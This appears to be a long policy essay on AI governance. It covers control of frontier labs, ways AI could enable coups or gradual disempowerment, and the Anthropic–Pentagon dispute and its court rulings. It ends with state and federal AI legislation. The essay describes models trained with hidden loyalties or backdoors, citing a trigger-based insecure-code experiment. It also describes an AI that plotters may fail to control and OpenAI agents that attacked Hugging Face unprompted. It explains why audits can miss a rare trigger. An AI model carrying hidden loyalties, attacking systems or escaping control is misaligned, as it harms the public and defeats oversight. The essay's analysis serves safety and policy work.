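| OpenAI | The board and the Foundation's safety committee | The Foundation, by replacing directors | Altman and the board, plus the safety committee for releases |
| Anthropic | The board and the trust, under the company's own policy | The trust, by replacing directors | Amodei and the board |
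| Google | Alphabet's board | Page and Brin, if they agree | Alphabet's chief executive and board |
| Meta | Meta's board | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, or a board he can replace |
| xAI | SpaceX's board | Musk | Musk, or a board he can replace |

Publicly traded companies must tell investors about risks that could seriously affect their share price, and California requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. The two attorneys general could object if OpenAI broke its agreement with them, but they would probably have to go to court to stop a release.

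Ordinary shareholders have little say in any of this. According to The Straits Times, Meta pushed back for years against investors who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. Shareholder votes couldn't make the company address these concerns, but outside pressure eventually led it to agree in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve them.

Financial commitments still limit what the founders can do. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. The founders could vote for a year's pause, but Anthropic would still have to pay these bills.

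On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anyone who wants safety to come before profit will like the promise to resist business pressure, but resisting political pressure is more awkward because voters also use it to influence companies.

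### Why rulers need other people

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Parliamentary staff barricaded the doors, many soldiers avoided using force, and 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it within hours. The constitution allowed the assembly to overrule him, but its members could do so only because the soldiers didn't stop them from voting.

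A plot against a democracy usually needs many people, and any of them may expose it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of warning someone. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 82%. Real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, so the true figures would differ, but needing fewer people would still help them.

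Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle if it surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters, and warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

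### Three ways to seize power with AI

The most visible way to escape democratic checks begins when a government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems because they are cheaper or better, and makes the systems obey whoever is in charge. A human officer swears to uphold the constitution and may refuse an illegal order, but every copy of an AI system trained to treat the president's word as final would carry it out. The president wouldn't have to hide the design, since an army is supposed to obey its commander-in-chief. Many people might see the danger only when the president gave an order that human soldiers would have refused.

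A hidden loyalty would be harder to notice. People who control a model's training, such as a chief executive or a few engineers, could teach it to serve them secretly. The model would behave normally in tests, and the company would sell it to ministries, banks and armed forces. At the right moment, its copies would act for whoever planted the loyalty. Models now help to build their successors, so a compromised model might also pass the loyalty on without an engineer's help.

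In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can pass the usual tests and still have a hidden purpose, though inserting flaws on cue is much simpler than serving one person competently and secretly for years.

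A few people with exclusive access to a system far better at strategy, persuasion and hacking than anything available to others could use it to increase their power until they could stage a coup. The AI wouldn't have to be disloyal to anyone. Such exclusive access could arise because one company pulls far ahead, or because a few executives inside a company keep its best model for themselves. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz says automating AI research is the core business plan in Anthropic's filing, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

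Exclusive access is also a side effect of some kinds of restraint, such as Anthropic's withholding of Mythos and OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking abilities. Both companies had good reasons, but a company that withholds a dangerous model while using it internally has a tool that outsiders can't match and may not fully understand. A pause in training avoids this problem because it doesn't create a more capable model for insiders to keep.

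*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways AI could help people seize power. Plotters might take over an existing army, a private group might build its own force of AI-controlled weapons, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The last would differ least from how democracies already fail, since elected leaders in several countries have weakened courts and the press without AI.

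### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could also lose control without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI replaces workers and soldiers, institutions have less reason to serve people.

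The public could lose democratic control even if no company intends it. If one company replaces staff with AI to cut costs, its competitors have to follow or lose business. As wages shrink, the government relies more on taxing AI companies, so it has more reason to please them than to please the workers AI replaced. People with less income then find it harder to win political support for rules that would protect them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without hostile AI or a single great advance in the technology.

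Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike that halved wages would cost it 40% of its revenue. If AI reduced the share from wages to 20%, the same strike would cost only 10%, and the government could ignore the strikers for much longer.

Oil-rich countries offer an imperfect test. Several Gulf monarchies rely largely on oil revenue, tax their citizens lightly and give them few political rights. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but has remained one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Today's democracies would start from a position more like Norway's.

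Politicians also listen to pensioners, most of whom no longer work, because pensioners vote. This suggests that citizens can keep their influence without being economically necessary, at least while elections work. The gradual route is more dangerous when combined with the sudden ones, because votes protect people only if those who control the army and police accept the result.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. But mass unemployment could interrupt it by leading voters to tax or restrict AI long before they lost the power to do so. However, a country that fears losing its lead may hesitate to do either, and by the time most voters had lost their jobs, the strongest companies could be rich enough to resist them.

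### Whom does Amodei fear most?

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought it more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. In the essay, Amodei ranks those who might use AI to seize power or hold on to it, starting with the one that worries him most:

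1. The Chinese Communist Party
2. Democracies that have advanced AI
3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres
4. AI companies

China comes first because it combines strong AI companies with an autocratic government and a large surveillance system. Democracies come second because they need powerful AI to defend themselves but could turn it on their own citizens. The Decoder reported that Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons is having too few "fingers on the button". Davidson and colleagues have the same fear about an army loyal to one leader.

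Amodei includes AI companies among the actors that could escape democratic checks, which he admits is awkward for him. They have the data centres, the best models and the most expertise, and some could try to manipulate the hundreds of millions of people who use their products every day. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He thinks ordinary corporate governance probably isn't enough to control this risk, because it is meant to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies promise not to build private stocks of weapons, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accounting for it, and not to use their products for propaganda.

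By that standard, Anthropic's special shares aren't enough. They determine who chooses the directors, but they don't stop an executive from running thousands of copies of an unreleased model for private purposes.

Davidson and colleagues rank the leaders of AI projects alongside heads of state among those who might use AI to escape democratic checks, while Amodei ranks AI companies last. Their views may be closer than these rankings suggest. A head of state already has an army and police, whereas a company would need much more capable AI to make up for lacking them. An alliance between the two could be the most dangerous arrangement, since the company could supply loyal AI systems and the head of state the legal authority to use them.

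Quartz mocked the essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". The Decoder reported that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps American immigration authorities track migrants. Putting China first suits an American company that wants tighter controls on chip exports, but including AI companies doesn't obviously help Anthropic. Amodei's reasons for including them would be just as good coming from someone else.

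### How far do these arguments hold?

The four routes need different abilities from AI, and some existing checks would survive longer than others.

| Route | What AI would have to do | Checks that could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one leader | Replace most soldiers or key officials | Courts, legislatures that control budgets, and the remaining human staff |
| Hidden loyalty | Keep a secret aim through testing, then act on it competently | Whistleblowers, outside audits and buyers who use several suppliers |
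| Exclusive access | Far outperform anything that rivals or governments have | Close rivals, police and intelligence agencies |
| Gradual loss of influence | Do most paid work more cheaply than people | Elections, taxes on AI companies, and strikes while employers still need workers |

An army is the hardest state institution to automate. Software could take over a tax office quite quickly, but holding a capital city requires soldiers or robots, and building enough robots would take years. A legislature would have to pay for them, so it would have several chances to ask whom the machines would obey. An elected leader might get further by automating prosecutors and police intelligence, which wouldn't require many robots.

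The risk from exclusive access depends on one group being far ahead. If courts, legislatures and rival companies had AI of similar quality, they could use it to detect hacking and expose a plot. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so none seems to have such an advantage now. But a lead of a few months might be enough if automated research speeds up progress as much as some developers expect.

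Anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI to hand that power over. Removing the people who could stop the plotter also removes many of the people who could stop the AI. This risk might deter a sensible plotter, but an overconfident one could cause the loss of control that safety researchers fear. Preventing human coups may therefore require much of the same work as preventing AI takeovers.

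The attack on Hugging Face provides a little evidence about capability, because it shows that a large group of AI agents can already coordinate an attack that would once have needed many human accomplices. It isn't an example of loyalty to a leader, since nobody had told OpenAI's agents to carry it out.

### What could stop an insider?

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for companies and governments. A company could publish a specification of how each model should behave and whose instructions it should put first. Legislators and customers could then see whether a military system would put a president's orders above the law. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models under which they should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

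A published specification of how a model should behave is useful against loyalty that a leader builds in openly, but it can't reveal a hidden loyalty, because the model's actual training may differ from the specification. The company can also rewrite the specification or train special models that don't follow it. And if a model is trained to refuse illegitimate orders, voters may reasonably ask who decided which orders count as illegitimate.

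Separation of duties means that nobody can change a model's training or run it without safeguards unless someone else approves. If each of two employees has a 5% chance of going along with a plot, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is 0.25%. The chance is much higher if both report to the executive behind the plot. The second approval should therefore come from someone the chief executive can't dismiss. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt protection against chief executives but hasn't promised to adopt it alone.

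Audits for hidden loyalties need to go beyond questioning the model. If a secret instruction takes effect in one conversation out of a million, auditors who try 10,000 random conversations have only a 1% chance of finding it. If the trigger is a secret password, they have almost no chance. They would do better to inspect the training data, the records of who changed it and the model's internal workings. Davidson and colleagues want developers to carry out such audits, but an auditor would have difficulty investigating whether a model is secretly loyal to the chief executive if that executive could dismiss them.

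Broad access protects against a small group having abilities that nobody else has. Altman argued in June that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a few companies or governments (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). His argument suits a company that sells AI to the public, and OpenAI later made an exception for Astra. Releasing everything would prevent a monopoly but also give criminals the same tools.

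Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, though not necessarily with everyone. A company could give its strongest model to legislative researchers, courts, independent auditors and opposition parties as well as to the executive branch. More people would then know what the model could do, and they could use it to check how the government was using its own copy. Each additional user would also increase the risk of a leak, so the company would need good security and a fair way to choose who got access.

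The simplest safeguard for governments is to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army divides its AI equally among three companies, a hidden loyalty in one company's model affects a third of the army's AI, and the other systems can help stop it. The protection is weaker if all three suppliers trained their models on the same compromised data. Using several suppliers also costs more, and their systems may work together less smoothly. But a legislature that controls the military budget could require multiple suppliers without first passing a general law on AI.

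## May a company refuse what an elected government asks?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The government threatened to force the company to comply, then stopped buying from it and told military contractors to do the same. By late November one federal court had ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and another had upheld a ban on Anthropic's products in defence work. Neither court decided who should set limits on military AI.

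### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a version called Claude Gov with fewer restrictions than the public one. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Only the contract imposed these limits. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model the department had installed.

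The department seemed content with this. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. But that autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for all the department's AI contracts.

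Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It objected to mass surveillance partly because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and partly because lawmakers hadn't considered AI's abilities when they wrote existing law.

The department also had practical objections. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the court found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. But Michael's worry about exceptions was reasonable, because a commander under attack would have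 little time to call a company for permission.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger and essential. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he had already offered to help it move to another supplier.

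On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the department. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But government lawyers later argued in California that no agency had yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

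### What did the courts decide?

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction, blocking the government's measures while that case continued. She wrote in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the public policy question of who decides which military uses are safe was "not for this Court to answer". The department was free to stop using Claude, but she thought the government had probably broken the law by going much further. Trump's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from designing its website with Claude, and Hegseth's would have shut out a defence contractor whose customer service chatbot ran on it.

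On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered that case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of AI during a war. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the judges had decided only that the designation could stay in force for the time being, and National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* objected that Blanche was treating this as an endorsement.

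Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and Anthropic won most of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government later dropped this claim and argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

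Lin also ruled that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting, and that Hegseth had no power to order such a broad boycott. She rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. Her ruling left the department free to end its contracts with the company lawfully.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this case involved a more broadly worded law.

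| | Lin's ruling, August | D.C. Circuit's ruling, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the supplier have to intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
| Was a chance to respond afterwards enough? | No | Yes |
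| Result | The designation and the wider boycott were unlawful | The ban in defence work stands |

Both courts could be right about the laws they interpreted. In the D.C. Circuit's view, Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to do certain things, whatever its reasons. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" and did not disagree with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

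The D.C. Circuit and Lin disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the refusal had prompted the action, because the department had kept working with Anthropic through years of public campaigning for AI safety. Lin pointed out that the department had also accepted the two restrictions for years, and had first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute reached the press. The refusal and the publicity came so close together that neither argument is conclusive. But Michael gave both as reasons in his memo, so it is hard to believe that the publicity played no part.

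The D.C. Circuit's interpretation could affect many other suppliers. National Law Review warns that the government could now designate a software company a supply chain risk because the company can cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The ruling could also discourage safeguards against coups. A developer that trains its model to refuse a president's illegal orders is limiting what the model will do, so the Pentagon could use the same reasoning to exclude that developer.

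On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

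Meanwhile, the department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to help the military analyse data and find targets. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

### Did OpenAI do what Anthropic had refused to do?

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal looks like a clear case of displacement, except that OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had found a better way to protect them. OpenAI published parts of the contract, which allow this comparison.

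| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where it is legal | At first, compliance with existing law. Days later, a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires a human |
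| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own safety systems and its security-cleared staff |

The original surveillance clause promised only that existing law would be obeyed, which didn't address the main point in dispute, Anthropic's complaint that existing law permits too much. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and in early March the company added the stronger clause. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement to use its models. On paper, this brought OpenAI close to Anthropic's position on surveillance.

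The weapons clause is still weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, because it protects human control only where another rule already requires it. OpenAI says its contract locks in those rules as they stood when it signed, so that the department couldn't loosen the limit by changing its policy. Outsiders can't check this without the full contract.

OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had, because it runs its models on its own cloud systems and decides what safeguards they have. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his company's place, and he may have underestimated how useful the layer could be. But OpenAI's arrangement is an odd one for the department to prefer if its main fear was that a supplier might interfere with a model. The D.C. Circuit's definition of manipulation seems to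 fit OpenAI's safeguards at least as well as Anthropic's contract clauses.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal changed what the military did. Anthropic's contract already prohibited both uses, and nobody has shown that the department later used another company's AI for either one. Much of this work is secret, so the lack of public evidence isn't strong evidence that the department didn't do so.

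The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic did not refuse to help with warfare in general, and Claude kept doing other military work. In June, an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed 156 people, according to Amnesty International. He said Anthropic didn't know whether Claude had been used in the strike, but that such a use wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines.

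The refusal changed who did the work, but only gradually. The department needed about six months to replace Claude, even though Google, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply GenAI.mil. The government also remained interested in Anthropic's best technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it. The Pentagon had other suppliers, but a company with a model that nobody else can match is hard to replace.

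Anthropic lost the defence work but stayed at the frontier. It had told the California court that the full measures would cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. But Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures, and by September the D.C. Circuit could cite reports that investors valued the company at more than $900 billion. A smaller company without such fast-growing commercial sales might not have survived long enough to win in court. Trade associations told Lin that government contractors feared similar treatment, so the next supplier may keep quiet.

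The refusal's clearest effect was to draw public attention to contract terms for military AI, which rarely get much. The dispute made them front-page news and gave OpenAI a reason to strengthen its surveillance clause. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. If the refusal limited surveillance at all, it probably did so through this publicity rather than through the government's loss of Claude.

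Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had a similar result. It kept Google out of the work for several years, but the military still got its system. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, and Claude later became part of the Maven system that Palantir built. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. By the end of that year, its Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil.

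### The case for leaving it to elected officials

Hegseth argued that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Americans can vote out a president but not Amodei. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, none of them approved by voters, officers would have to check before each mission which company's software they could use.

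Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, puts the argument more carefully. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Replacing Claude took six months, which supports his objection, because a supplier can have real power over a customer that needs that long to switch.

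The best reply is that this argument justifies choosing another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed, but not punishing the company for refusing. Anthropic also hadn't withdrawn anything the military relied on. The department had agreed to the two restrictions and then asked to change the terms.

"Elected officials" also doesn't quite describe who would have decided. Hegseth isn't elected, and government lawyers would in practice have determined what counted as "all lawful uses." When the work is secret, voters can't judge it, and few legislators or courts can see it. By Bovens's definition, a department that decides in private what the law allows isn't accountable for that decision until some other body can question it.

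### The case for letting a supplier decline

Anthropic's argument about outdated law is strongest on surveillance. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from their phone company, yet government agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. This once threatened relatively few people because analysts didn't have time to study more. AI could combine location data with purchases, social media posts and public records to build a profile of almost everyone. Congress never voted to allow that, and a supplier that refuses to help preserves some of the protection that analysts' limited time once provided, until legislators decide.

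The argument about weapons is mostly about reliability, which engineers judge all the time. If a company that makes aircraft parts says a part will fail above a certain temperature, nobody sees this as an attempt to control the air force. Anthropic knows more than the department about how Claude tends to fail. But a reliability argument should no longer apply when the model improves, and the military needs some way to test whether it has.

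The best reply is that a company shouldn't decide when the law is out of date. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, saying he didn't want to be complicit in escalating the war. Many people who admire Anthropic's refusal dislike Musk's, but Anthropic and Musk both overrode the wishes of an elected government at war because they feared the consequences of helping it.

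The cases differ in how much choice they left the government. Anthropic stated its limits in advance, wrote them into a contract and offered to help the military switch to a competitor. Ukraine had no comparable network to turn to, so Musk's refusal was much closer to a veto. Secretly weakening a model would be worse than either refusal, because the customer wouldn't know it needed an alternative. It would also be the kind of sabotage the supply chain laws were meant to prevent.

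A company's refusal to supply a government is easiest to defend when the government can use another supplier, but then it is also least likely to prevent anything. If one company's AI became far better than everyone else's, its refusals would start to work, but its executives would have a power over national policy that nobody had given them.

### The case for Congress

Congress could settle by law what neither Hegseth nor Amodei had the authority to settle alone. If it banned mass surveillance with AI, the department couldn't get around the ban by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI. The ban would also bind the next president, and voters could replace the legislators who wrote it. If Congress instead debated the practice and expressly allowed it, Anthropic could no longer argue that the law was out of date. It could still decline the work, but it would be disagreeing with a public decision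 instead of setting a limit where the law had none.

Without such a law, the courts have had to apply two supply chain laws that do not settle whether a supplier may restrict military uses of AI. Congress wrote one in 2010, when it was worried that a global technology industry would expose the military to attacks on its networks, and the other dates from 2018. Judges therefore had to decide the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions partly by asking whether "manipulate" is a broader word than "subvert". When the dispute began, no federal law banned autonomous weapons either. The department's own policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the department can change it.

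The strongest objection to a legal ban on AI surveillance is that it works only if the executive obeys it, and the executive may interpret the law in secret. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. It later justified this with a reading of the Patriot Act that the public didn't know about. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the Act had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it. A ban on AI surveillance would therefore need inspectors with access to secret systems, regular reports to Congress and protection for people who expose violations.

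Congress may also do nothing, or act too late. A supplier's refusal is then one of the few limits available, even if its democratic legitimacy is weak. But that limit lasts only as long as the supplier keeps refusing, and in 2026 the military found a replacement the same day.

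## Can legislatures and voters set binding limits in time?

American states have shown that a legislature can write a binding AI law in under a year. But the laws in California and New York mostly require developers to publish and report information, and neither lets an official stop a dangerous model before release. Congress hasn't passed any law overseeing frontier models. The Democrats who won both chambers in November 2026 want to pass one, but they don't have enough votes to override President Trump's veto.

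Most of the delay in bringing New York's RAISE Act into force came after the legislature passed it. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, introduced the bill in March 2025, and both houses had passed it by June. Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul took another six months and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. She signed it in December. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gave companies a year to prepare, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during that year. The whole process will have taken 22 months, about three times the American lead over China.

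Much of this delay is avoidable. California's SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. A long notice period also gives companies time to fight a law. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

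### What the rules require

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must do | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
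| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Executive order on government access, June 2026 | Companies that choose to take part | Give the government access to their models | No penalty, because access is voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Arrange internal and external audits | No legal penalty |

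SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, because a large developer that ignores its own published framework can face a fine. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and explains why. The fines are also tiny for the companies that matter most. Anthropic brings in roughly $69 billion a year, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

Another California bill, SB 813, uses a reward instead of a fine. As introduced in 2025, it would have the state license private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. This could bring in outside auditors quickly. But developers would choose their own certifiers, who would have a reason to be lenient to win their business.

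### Who can overrule the states?

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. The technology industry wants Congress to preempt state AI laws so that companies have one set of rules to follow instead of 50. An industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI.

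Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language by November. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

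EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is probably right, since an executive order can direct government lawyers but can't repeal a statute. Lawsuits and the loss of federal money can still pressure states. Colorado rewrote its Act before any court had ruled on xAI and the Justice Department's challenges to it.

The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Their June draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reports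 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

Trahan has since proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. Amodei wants something similar. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte hasn't agreed to her changes and that she may go ahead without him.

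A federal floor seems better suited to a fast-moving technology, because a state can act if Congress sets the standard too low or doesn't update it. The burden on frontier developers would be modest. CCIA's chief executive gave age checks as an example of conflicting rules, because some laws require companies to verify users' ages and others restrict the data they could use to do it. This conflict is a real problem for companies with consumer products, but it has little to do with testing whether a model can help build a weapon. The National Governors Association suggests that the federal government oversee national and international risks, while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

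### What the midterms made possible

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is enough to pass any bill in the House, but a Senate minority can block most bills with a filibuster, because ending debate takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
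| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |

Winning over the four Republican senators needed to break a filibuster looks achievable for a narrow bill on catastrophic risk. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have already pushed for action, according to the podcast host Wiblin, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ted Cruz told the Associated Press he hopes the parties can find common ground on the subject. Winning over the eleven needed to override a veto would be much harder. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but they would still face the veto, so persuading Trump would reduce the number of Republicans they need by seven in the Senate and 31 in the House.

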